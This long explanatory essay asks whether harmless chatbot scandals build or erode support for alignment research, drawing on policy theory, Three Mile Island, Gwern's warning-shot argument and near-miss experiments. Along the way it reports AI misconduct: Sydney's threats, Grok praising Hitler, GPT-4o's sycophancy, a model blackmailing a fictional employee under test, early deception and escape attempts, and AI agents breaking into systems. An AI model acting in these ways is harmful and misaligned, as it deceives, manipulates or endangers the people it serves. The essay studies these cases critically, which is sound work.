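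The obvious objection is that this philosophy suits a company that wants to ship products. Nolan (2025) collected several versions of it in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 discussions, disputed the company's account of its history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the release was already iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. He suspected that the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on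 the public".

A company can profit from a true conclusion, so the commercial motive does not settle whether the conclusion is true. Robert Trager, who codirects the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a problem that does not depend on OpenAI's motives. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones.

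In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one writer, speaking personally rather than for MIRI, argues that change can be continuous and still be too fast for anyone to learn from. OpenAI expected continuous progress, but it also expected AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s. The writer's deeper objection is that trial and error works only for errors that people survive, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson of a fatal one.

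OpenAI has partly conceded the point. In its 2023 plan, it said it would change course if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still counted iterative deployment among the most important things the company had figured out, but he denied that it was OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected that developers and governments would sometimes have to solve serious alignment problems together before going further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credited iterative deployment with lessons from a model that only its own staff had been using, which suggests that a developer can sometimes get the practice without a public scandal.

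Who gets the practice also matters for alignment research. OpenAI learned something from the GPT-4o episode, since it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. But the argument is that society will learn too, and when a company diagnoses and repairs its own product in private, legislators and outside researchers get little practice beyond reading the company's explanation and deciding whether to believe it.

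### From attention to policy

An alarmed public does not write laws or research budgets, so the hopeful case also needs an account of how attention becomes policy. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known one in the 1980s. He wanted to know why governments take up some problems and neglect others that are just as serious, and he described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

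- The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as problems for government, often because of a disaster, a complaint or a worrying statistic.
- The policy stream consists of proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists develop and revise, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the national mood and pressure from organized groups.

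A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Most of the time, a problem has no agreed solution, or the solution has no political support. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs wait for a window and try to attach their proposal to whatever problem is getting attention. They need to have the proposal ready, because the window closes when interest fades or another story takes over.

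Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an occasion, such as a disaster, that can create an opportunity for policy change. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes these events as sudden, rare and harmful. They reveal present harm or the possibility of worse, which gives people grounds to say that existing policy has failed. Groups then mobilize around that failure, and the discussion may become intense enough for policy to change. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, used natural disasters and industrial accidents as his examples and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Afterwards, interested groups often fought over whether to expand the issue or contain it.

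The dispute over Sydney follows that pattern. People worried about alignment tried to expand the issue from one search engine to AI systems in general. Microsoft contained it by describing it as a problem with long chat sessions. Microsoft was one of the world's largest companies and had a product to defend, while the AI safety field was tiny.

Support also depends on the kind of damage a failure does. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, found that outrage over the highly visible damage from the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. A chatbot scandal is also highly visible, but people see a conversation rather than physical damage, and the harm that worries alignment researchers lies entirely in the future.

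### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the best precedent for a nearly harmless failure that changed regulation. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, but the control room's instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realize that cooling water was escaping as steam. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the reactor core partly melted.

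Very little radiation got out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem above the normal background, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Investigators detected no effects on anyone's health.

The reaction to Three Mile Island was out of proportion to the injuries. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay that treats the accident as a model for AI, reports that about 60 percent of Americans supported building nuclear plants before the accident and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45 percent. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate. The NRC tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency drills, and expanded its resident inspector program until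 every plant had at least two inspectors. That program had begun in 1977, so part of the solution was already in place when the accident created an opportunity for reform.

The accident at Three Mile Island also drew attention partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a corporate cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before. Journalists kept comparing the accident to the film, and spokesmen for the plant gave reassurances that they later had to withdraw. Earlier nuclear accidents in the United States, some of them fatal, had attracted far less attention. People were also afraid of the technology without understanding it. In one poll, 36 percent of respondents expected a mushroom cloud. This suggests that the public might support alignment research without understanding alignment, but people who misunderstand a danger may also demand the wrong remedy.

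Sources disagree about how much the Three Mile Island accident achieved. NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* credits it with the greatest impact on nuclear regulation of any single event in history. Birkland thought that its intangible effects had produced less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* doubts that the official reforms did much to reduce the risk of a meltdown, and gives more credit to the industry's self-policing. Some of the disagreement arises because the NRC counts rules, which it wrote itself, while Birkland looks at politics. Nobody disputes that the accident changed regulation, but it is less certain that those changes made reactors much safer.

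A chatbot scandal lacks the clear danger and large financial losses of the Three Mile Island accident. That accident was a near miss. The reactor core had begun to melt, and people could picture what would have happened if it had gone on melting. When Sydney described stealing nuclear codes, it had no means of doing so, and nobody knew how many steps separated that message from a real attempt. The accident also gave the nuclear industry strong financial reasons to prevent another, because it ruined an expensive reactor and crews did not finish removing the fuel until 1990. Microsoft had less reason to prevent another scandal, since it only had to shorten some conversations.

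The NRC already licensed and inspected every US commercial reactor. No American agency had similar power over chatbots in 2023, so lawmakers who wanted to respond had much more work to do.

The difference in remedies matters even more for research. Engineers in 1979 knew how to make more reliable valves and clearer instruments and how to train operators better, whereas alignment researchers want money largely because they don't know the remedy yet. A legislator who funds them cannot promise that the next chatbot will behave well, but one who requires a content filter or a warning label can point to a visible change within months. Even a successful campaign after a scandal could therefore lead to rules about what chatbots may say without funding research into why they say it.

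### Many small alarms

Chatbot scandals might win support for alignment research even if none is comparable to Three Mile Island. Some advocates reject the assumption that governments will act only after an AI system has killed people, and find it grim that colleagues hope for such an event. They point out that concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years without a catastrophe, and very fast since the start of 2026. They think people care but are not paying attention, so smaller incidents and deliberate campaigns, such as public statements by experts, could together be enough to make governments act.

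They also think that comparisons with oil spills and reactor accidents are misleading. Politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were not at stake. An AI disaster might kill everyone, including the politicians, who should treat it like the threat of war once they realize this. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

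The argument's weak point is the phrase "once they realize this". A critic replied that most people change such beliefs when something visceral happens, not when they work out where their interests lie. The critic thought that something fictional, like a film or a video game, could have this effect, which fits the role of *The China Syndrome* in 1979. Minor chatbot scandals also play little part in the argument. Its supporters' example of a useful small incident is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. AI agents broke into real computer systems in that attack, which is much more serious than a chatbot insulting someone.

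Still, repeated scandals can together be stronger evidence than any one of them. To use invented numbers, suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers have no reliable way to control their chatbots, and that a public scandal is one and a half times as likely if this is true as if it is false. One scandal raises that estimate to about 14 percent, and five scandals, each with the same weight, raise it to about 46 percent.

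Some scandals will carry more weight than others. After Sydney, a person may conclude that companies rush their products out, and will then expect more scandals whether or not anybody knows how to control a chatbot. Each new scandal then adds little evidence that chatbots are hard to control. A later scandal is stronger evidence if it comes from a careful company, or if the same failure recurs after a serious attempt to fix it.

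Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) argues from failed attempts to fix chatbots. It appeared after Grok had produced millions of sexualized edits of people's photographs, some of them of minors, and it treats this and the MechaHitler episode as symptoms of one deeper problem. The article argues that such incidents keep happening even though AI companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to prevent them, and it compares later fixes to patching holes in a dam that is about to burst. There is evidence that xAI tried to make Grok reflect Musk's opinions, and Grok often did the opposite. If the owner of a chatbot cannot get the behavior he wants now, nobody should expect developers to control systems that are smarter than they are.

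Alignment advocates hope people will make this generalization, and the argument from motive is its best part. The photo edits fit it less well. When Grok put a woman in a bikini at a user's request, it was following instructions too faithfully, and xAI could have restricted the feature before release. But Grok also kept undressing people in photos after xAI had tried to stop it, which is stronger evidence.

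The article also shows that a scandal can lead to demands for AI safety measures that leave out alignment research. It calls for independent testing of advanced models, legal liability for developers, tighter security and international cooperation, but makes no specific request for research money. It was also prompted by a scandal with victims, and it cites MechaHitler, which by itself was closer to harmless, as supporting evidence seven months after that incident.

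### When a fix hides the next warning

Small alarms can add up only if people keep noticing them. In the same passage where he welcomed the Sydney scandal, Mowshowitz warned that developers might respond with "doomed precautions", which would keep later, more effective alarms from going off in public. Everyone involved would then believe that things were fine, partly because their jobs depended on it.

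Bing had a crude precaution of this kind, a filter that deleted some of the chatbot's worst messages. Suppose a chatbot writes a threatening reply in one conversation in ten thousand, and the developer adds a filter that catches 99 percent of them. Users will then see such a reply in one conversation in a million, and the chatbot will look a hundred times safer, although the model behind it has not changed. If a more capable version later learns to do something worse, the public will have had years of reassuring experience with the chatbot.

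A filter does not have to have this effect. It can also count what it catches, which would give the developer a better record of the problem than scattered screenshots. The danger is in treating the absence of visible failures as proof that the problem is gone. Mowshowitz drew this distinction in July 2026, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He wrote that releasing systems step by step can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that those who patch the marginal issue "over and over" are sitting on a time bomb.

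## Why might a harmless failure teach that misbehavior is trivial?

Some writers think that public chatbot failures will reassure people because each one ends without harm. If they are right, Sydney and MechaHitler made it harder to win support for alignment research, and more scandals like them would make it even harder.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern made this case most fully in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, about a year and a half after Sydney appeared. People had just found that they could bring out a Sydney-like persona in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 by asking for it by name. The model had presumably learned the character from the many articles and posts about Sydney in its training text. The chatbot that had threatened people had become a sort of mascot by then, and the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY" that same month, August 2024.

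The argument is that calling a chatbot's threat a "warning shot" is an interpretation. Another person can read the same words and conclude that the product has a minor bug and that the alarmed people are treating software as a person. The event cannot settle the disagreement, because by definition nothing bad has happened yet. Gwern compares it to soldiers at a checkpoint in Iraq or Afghanistan who fire to make a car stop. If the car keeps coming and they kill the people inside, newspapers report a shooting rather than a warning shot. In the same way, people would call any AI failure bad enough to end the argument a disaster.

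Skeptics often say that deception by AI systems is a theoretical worry, and that they will care once there is a warning shot, in which a model tries to deceive someone and fails. Some expect many such failures before any real danger, since weak models will presumably try first. Gwern replies that when a model is too weak to manipulate anyone, its attempts will be transparent and probably funny, in the way that it's funny when a small child coldly threatens to kill you.

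Adults can laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up to have ordinary morals. Gwern suspects that the parents of a child with a severe developmental disorder do not laugh, because they may one day have to look after a strong thirty-year-old with the self-control of a three-year-old. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI systems develop, so the present clumsiness of chatbots is a poor reason to expect them to turn out well, though the comparison does not show that they will turn out badly.

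Repeated harmless failures make the problem worse. After a near miss, people may become frightened, or they may decide that the danger was exaggerated and take more risks. Gwern gives the example of the Cold War. When someone lists the times commanders almost ordered a nuclear attack, someone else replies that no city was destroyed, so the list only proves how safe everyone was.

In workplaces this habit is called normalization of deviance, which means accepting repeated departures from safe behavior because none has yet ended badly. It usually takes several overlapping faults to blow up a steel plant, and the staff will have seen most of them before without an explosion. They also have reasons to keep working, so they take each day without an accident as evidence that the fault is tolerable. After the explosion, investigators find many warnings that everybody had learned to ignore. Researchers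 have tested parts of this account in experiments on near misses.

With chatbots, people also get used to the failures by joking about them. Users set Sydney's lines to music and passed around memes, while Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, treated its outbursts as bugs to patch. Gwern thinks the patches fixed nothing fundamental, but that together with the jokes they stopped people from being alarmed by Sydney. A threatening reply from Llama 3.1 drew little reaction. Eventually Sydney's long record of harmless outbursts becomes an argument against worrying.

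### What would count against it?

Gwern's argument is hard to test. It predicts that people will laugh at a scandal, but if they get scared and act instead, a defender can say that the event must have been a disaster and not a warning shot. Gwern sometimes avoids this problem, for instance by allowing that a near miss can frighten people into taking a danger seriously. But Gwern also claims outright that there will be no warning shots, and the reasons given support only the weaker claim that people can always find a way not to recognize one.

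Three Mile Island shows that a near miss can still lead to reform, at least when it destroys a reactor in an industry that already has a regulator. Investigators detected no injuries, and the industry had good reason to present the accident as a contained fault, but regulation changed anyway.

The weaker claim makes predictions that could fail. Alarm should decline from one scandal to the next if the two are about equally serious. People who hear that a company fixed its chatbot should worry less than people who heard only about the failure. Those who have seen the most outbursts, such as engineers and heavy users, should be the calmest. If a later scandal of the same size caused as much alarm as Sydney did, the argument would be wrong about chatbots even if it were right about steel plants. These predictions are hard to test, though, because no two scandals are the same size and attention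 also depends on other news that week.

### What a patch proves

Much of the dispute is about how people should react when a company fixes its chatbot. In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben have both read about a chatbot's outburst. Before it, each thought there was a 30 percent chance that developers have a deep problem controlling such systems. Both think an outburst is twice as likely if developers have this problem as if they don't. A 30 percent probability is odds of 3 to 7, which the outburst doubles to 6 to 7, or about 46 percent.

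The company then patches the chatbot, and the behavior doesn't come back. Anna thinks a lasting patch is half as likely if the problem is deep as if it isn't, so her odds halve to 3 to 7, which puts her back at 30 percent. Ben thinks a patch would hide the symptom either way, so he learns nothing from it and stays at 46 percent.

Anna and Ben agree about what the outburst meant but disagree about what a patch proves, and their disagreement grows with every scandal. After three outbursts, each followed by a lasting patch and each counting as fresh evidence, Anna is still at 30 percent and Ben has reached about 77 percent, even though both have followed the same news and reasoned consistently.

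Anna, however, is only back where she began, so she has not learned that misbehavior is trivial. To end up less worried than before the scandal, she would have to find the patch more reassuring than the outburst was alarming. If she thought a lasting patch was only a third as likely when the problem is deep as when it is shallow, her estimate would end at about 22 percent. Scandals do the harm Gwern expects only if people give patches that much weight or stop counting the outbursts as evidence.

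Ben is right about quick fixes. A cap on conversation length or an output filter can work about equally well on a shallow fault and a deep one, so its success is little evidence that the fault was shallow. Anna's view makes more sense when a company retrains a model and measures a lower rate of the bad behavior. Her reasoning also requires the fix to last, but at both Microsoft and xAI similar behavior returned in new forms.

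The supplement from If Anyone Builds It gives an example of a more convincing repair. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse, and the crew could not open the hatch without first venting the cabin, using controls behind the flames. Of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon, six succeeded. AI companies, by contrast, retrain a model until the bad behavior is rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it.

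OpenAI traced the flattery in GPT-4o to its reward signals, and xAI tested Grok's instructions line by line. Both companies found what they had changed, but neither explained what happened inside the model that led Grok from an instruction to be engaging to praise of Hitler, or GPT-4o from thumbs-up ratings to flattery. An engineer would need to understand that to predict the next failure.

People can also conclude that the chatbot misbehaved because it was not clever enough, which alignment researchers would find worse than indifference. The supplement describes a hypothetical terrorist who tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to notice it, so the world needs smarter models. Musk followed the same reasoning during the MechaHitler affair when he promised that the next foundation model would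 be much better. This reasoning is partly right, since GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the model before it. But if people respond to each failure of control by asking for more capability, the scandals will speed up the development that worries alignment researchers.

### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem, in which a premature alarm undermines a later one. They named it after an episode in June 2022, eight months before Sydney, when Google software engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. CNN (2022) reported that he had exchanged thousands of messages with it. Lemoine told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or nine who happened to know physics. According to Fortune (2022), he also said that LaMDA had talked about its rights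 and had changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

Lemoine had first taken his evidence to Google, where a vice president and the head of responsible innovation rejected it. The company put him on leave in June and fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security rules. It called his claims "wholly unfounded". Outside experts also rejected them. In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, Kahn (2022) wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

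*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, generalizes from Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was conscious to every alarm about AI. The most easily alarmed person raises the alarm too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it because the current technology does not justify it. By the time the technology improves, people have learned to see the concern as foolish, and it is hard to raise again. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think Lemoine was right. Their best guess is that neither LaMDA nor the chatbots of 2025 were conscious, though they say nobody knows. They are interested in how easily the moment passed. In science fiction, a machine that claims to have feelings crosses a bright red line, and only the villains ignore it. Real chatbots first crossed a "dull reddish-brown line" by imitating human writing, and companies got used to ignoring it as it slowly turned redder.

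They expect the same with deception and escape. Small, unimpressive attempts have already happened, and the supplement suggests that these have made researchers less likely to worry about later ones, so a slightly better attempt will not be news.

The first half of the Lemoine effect follows almost from logic alone. If people need different amounts of evidence before they speak up, the person who needs the least will usually speak first and will often be wrong. Whether society then stops listening is a question of fact, and one episode is very little evidence for a rule about all alarms. Early alarms are also often mistaken altogether. Victorian doctors warned that the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane, and the warning became hard to repeat, but this did no harm. The effect does harm only when a dismissed danger later becomes real, so a fair test would need a list of such cases,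 including those in which people did change their minds.

Even the case of consciousness fits the theory imperfectly. The supplement cites Anthropic's instructions for its chatbot Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's April 2025 rules for ChatGPT as signs that companies suppress chatbots' claims of consciousness without investigating whether they are true. OpenAI did tell ChatGPT not to raise the subject unprompted, which makes users less likely to have Lemoine's experience. But both companies told their chatbots to treat AI consciousness as an open question, whereas Google told Lemoine in 2022 that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. If ridicule had closed the subject for good, we would expect companies to have kept issuing flat denials.

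The reaction to Sydney is another difficulty for the theory. Almost no one took the alarm over LaMDA seriously, yet Sydney, the next alarming chatbot, got far more attention. This doesn't refute the theory, because Lemoine and Roose were worried about different things, but it suggests that ridiculing one alarm about chatbots need not weaken the next. The effect may also depend on the listener. The activist Holly Elmore argues that an event mainly moves people who had already worked out what it would mean.

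### The argument from COVID-19

Gwern and the Lemoine effect both suggest that people would take a larger failure seriously if nobody could laugh at it, but Nate Soares doubted this. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted as So8res (2022), he argued from the response to COVID-19. In early 2021 he had been telling people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He focused on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other agent to make it more harmful or more contagious. If advocates could not get the world to restrict this research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he saw no hope of getting it to restrict AI research.

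He thought the pandemic case should have been much easier than the AI case. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and he said the work's only supporters were a handful of researchers who thought it was cool and might help. AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to go ahead, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. Yet he judged that by October 2022 advocates had achieved approximately nothing on pandemics, despite "valiant effort".

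Kokotajlo, who had proposed the demanding definition of a warning shot two years earlier, replied that COVID was only one example. He argued that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and thought there might still be a 10 percent chance of a sane response to AI. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", such as chemical weapons, human cloning and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. This supports Soares's argument, since many people want AI. A third commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread very slowly although many governments had strong reasons to want them, which is harder for Soares to explain.

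The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that Soares had picked the wrong audience. They hoped a warning shot would influence AI companies and lead to more alignment work, and were not counting on a new law. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, guessed that a warning shot would have about an 80 percent chance of making people put more resources into alignment and build more capable systems more cautiously. Another reader disagreed and offered to bet against him. They were all thinking of something bigger than an embarrassing transcript, but Hubinger and Shah's objection also applies to small scandals, because a company can change its research without waiting for public opinion.

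Events have since weakened Soares's main example. In August 2025, the supplement from *If Anyone Builds It* still said that gain-of-function research continued largely unfettered around the world, and that the issue had perhaps become harder to address because it was now political. It acknowledged in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already issued notices in May and June about carrying out a presidential order on the subject, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). On July 20, 2026, the White House science office approved a policy that replaced a milder 2024 policy that provided for oversight, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk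 Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The ban is narrower than the one Soares wanted. It covers federally supported research, and officials have yet to decide what to do about private funding, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government plans to put the ban into effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories could shut down work the country needs to respond to outbreaks, so even people who want safe laboratories disagree about whether this is the right lesson. It is also hard to tell how much of the change is due to the pandemic and how much to a new administration.

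Still, "approximately nothing" is no longer accurate, because the American government did restrict the research, more than six years after the pandemic began. That undercuts the claim that governments never learn from a warning. But a response that slow might come too late for AI, since alignment researchers doubt there will be six years between a warning and a disaster.

### Faked or provoked

Someone who doesn't want to take a chatbot scandal seriously can also deny that the chatbot misbehaved. Screenshots are easy to forge. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a skeptic who fails to reproduce a conversation has learned little about whether it was real. A quick patch removes the evidence along with the behavior, because nobody outside the company can repeat the conversation once the product has changed.

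The best-known cases are hard to dismiss as forgeries, although it is fair to suspect an anonymous screenshot. Seth Lazar had a screen recording of Bing's threats, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all admitted that something had gone wrong.

The claim that users provoked the chatbot is harder to dismiss, because they often do. Critics make the same complaint about laboratory tests. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticized a documentary in which an interviewee claims that an Anthropic model had learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". She replied that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that result.

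Her correction matters to the claim that chatbots turn hostile spontaneously or often, but much less to the claim that developers cannot reliably prevent hostile behavior. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people should expect some of them to provoke it, so safeguards that fail under persistent provocation are still inadequate. However, a provoked failure cannot show how the chatbot would behave without provocation.

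Gwern expects this objection to get stronger with time. As developers train their models to suppress a persona like Sydney, users will need more elaborate prompts to bring it out, which makes it easier to blame the user. Skeptics can also say that a model trained on text about Sydney is only repeating a famous story. Both explanations may be correct in a particular case, but together they make any misbehavior that remains after a partly successful patch look less like the developer's problem.

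### The complaint about panic

In *2023*, her account of the year for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt argues that people panicked after Sydney, whereas Gwern thinks they shrugged. She treats Roose's article as a turning point. Kevin Scott of Microsoft remarked that a company normally handles a software bug by fixing it and apologizing to the customer, but this bug had produced "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". News outlets then competed to publish the most frightening headline, and by June TIME had a cover on the end of humanity. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later statement compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. People who expected AI to cause human extinction spoke at a US Senate forum and in the House of Lords. Weiss-Blatt believes they pushed policymakers toward extreme proposals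 about a hypothetical danger.

If she is right, scandals can draw attention to AI risk and still do damage, by leading governments to regulate the wrong thing and discrediting the people who raised the alarm. Techdirt's *2024*, her account of the following year, describes a backlash in which the panic peaked and then fell. Anyone who hopes scandals will help alignment research should take this possibility seriously, because the field would need public trust for much longer than a news story lasts.

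Her evidence that Sydney set off the panic is weaker. Roose's article came before the open letters, but so did the launch of ChatGPT, and the first letter used GPT-4 as its threshold. She also notes that many of its signers did not believe in an extinction risk and wanted to draw attention to other problems. She attributes much of the alarm to organizations that effective altruism funders had given half a billion dollars since 2014. If that money explains the campaign, Sydney may have been only a convenient story for it to use.

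Weiss-Blatt can call the reaction to Sydney a "panic" only because she has already concluded that the danger was imaginary, just as someone who calls Sydney a "warning shot" has concluded that it was real. The number of headlines cannot settle which of them is right. It also does not show what readers thought, since a person can click on a story about a lovesick chatbot because it is frightening or because it is funny.

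## What do people conclude from a failure that hurt no one?

Experiments can show what people conclude from a scandal, which headlines cannot. Researchers give similar groups different versions of an event and compare what the groups think or do next. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have done this for years with near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Their participants read about storms and space missions, not chatbots, but the experiments test the claim on which Gwern's argument depends, that a failure without harm weakens people's sense of danger.

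### How near misses affect caution

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, began by asking participants to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both very differently from the manager whose mission failed. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, so the result does not come only from people unfamiliar with dangerous technology.

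Next, Dillon and Tinsley had participants themselves choose between a safer and a riskier course for a Mars rover. In one experiment, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. In an interactive version with payoffs, students entered the rover's operations day by day and could look up estimates of wheel damage. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier course more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

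Dillon and Tinsley found that people perceived less risk after near misses but did not necessarily think that a failure had become less probable. They concluded that sensible updating, in which a rover's survival through several storms is evidence that storms may be less dangerous than the data suggested, did not fully explain this response. They suggest that the feeling of risk comes from association, while the probability estimate comes from following rules, so one can change without the other.

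Anna and Ben, the two imaginary readers who disagreed about what a patch proves, were both estimating risk. Real people might feel calmer after a harmless scandal without changing their estimate of the danger from AI. A survey that covered only the probability of an AI disaster would then miss the change that affects their behavior.

In the rover experiments, people who knew about near misses took more risk than people who had heard nothing about them. This comparison also makes the result more worrying for alignment advocates. It suggests that a good outcome can reassure people more than the near miss alarms them, as Gwern fears, at least in decisions about rovers.

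Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argued in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about past near misses can make people underestimate a hurricane, too. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, they found that both professional risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions against flooding or a possible hurricane after a near miss.

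### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Whether a near miss reassures people depends partly on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes a disaster that did not occur from one that almost happened. Dillon calls the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. A homeowner who hears that her house survived a hurricane may decide that the house is strong, but if she also hears that a tree fell a few feet from the bedroom, she may decide that she was lucky.

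Tinsley and colleagues tested the distinction with decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig as a storm approached. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier decisions. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect, but people who heard about a near miss of this kind were only about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss.

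If this asymmetry carries over to AI, a scandal that people read as "it held" will make them less cautious, while one that they read as "it almost failed" may do little more than prevent that. Even a well-explained scandal might then leave the public about as concerned as before.

Visible damage also affects how people interpret a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told participants about an approaching hurricane and varied what they knew about earlier ones. People who knew of a near miss without bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who knew of no near miss or people who knew of one with obvious damage. The groups had the same general appetite for risk but differed in optimism, which helped to explain their different decisions.

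Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more mixed. In the University at Buffalo's *Survivors’ near-miss experiences on 9/11 linked to post-traumatic stress* (2019), researchers asked 1,433 people whether they or someone close to them had had a near miss in the attacks of September 11, 2001. One had a brother-in-law who worked on the 90th floor and had called in sick. People with near misses reported more sudden, traumatic memories, which persisted over three years. They could easily imagine the alternative, because it had happened to thousands of others. House prices can also fall after a near miss. After a disaster narrowly missed one county, homes in its flood zones lost 19 percent of their value relative to other homes.

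A false alarm does not always make people ignore the next one, either. In 1996, people in South Carolina prepared for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and soon afterwards had to decide whether to flee Hurricane Fran. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found none. This is a small piece of evidence against the Lemoine effect, the claim that a premature alarm is hard to raise again. But people on that coast knew that hurricanes kill, and there is no comparable experience of an AI system escaping control.

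Prior knowledge of how often near misses become disasters may explain much of the disagreement between people who see a near miss as a warning and people who see it as a false alarm. Suppose an engineer knows from long records that one in a hundred leaks at a certain kind of plant ends in an explosion. Ten leaks in a month will alarm her, because she expects explosions in proportion to leaks. A new employee who doesn't know the ratio has to learn it from the leaks themselves. If he starts out treating every ratio from zero to one as equally likely, then after n harmless leaks he should put the chance that the next one causes an explosion at 1/(n + 2). That chance falls from one in three after the first leak to one in twelve after the tenth, so he is reasoning correctly when each harmless leak reassures him.

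Most people are in the new employee's position with chatbots, since nobody has records of how often a threatening reply leads to real harm. However, the formula only works if all incidents are of the same kind. A chatbot that can only write messages will have a harmless record however badly it behaves, and that record is very weak evidence about a later system that can use a computer. Repeated harmless scandals should reassure people about chatbots like Sydney, but not about more capable successors.

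### Which reading does a patched chatbot invite?

Sydney may not have been a near miss in the strict sense. The researchers use the term only for events that had a real chance of ending in disaster and avoided it by luck. Sydney hurt nobody mainly because it could not act on its threats, which was neither luck nor good engineering. The experiments therefore apply to chatbot scandals only if people react to them as they do to near misses.

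When a company patches a chatbot after a failure like this, people may mostly take it as evidence that the system for catching errors works. The failure leaves no visible damage, the company names a cause within days, and the behavior stops, at least for a while. Microsoft also told the public that most users would never encounter the problem.

Readers can conclude "it almost failed" only if they have information that short news stories usually leave out. OpenAI's postmortem disclosed, for example, that the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no reliable way to catch the problem before users did. Someone who read only that OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering chatbot would not know this.

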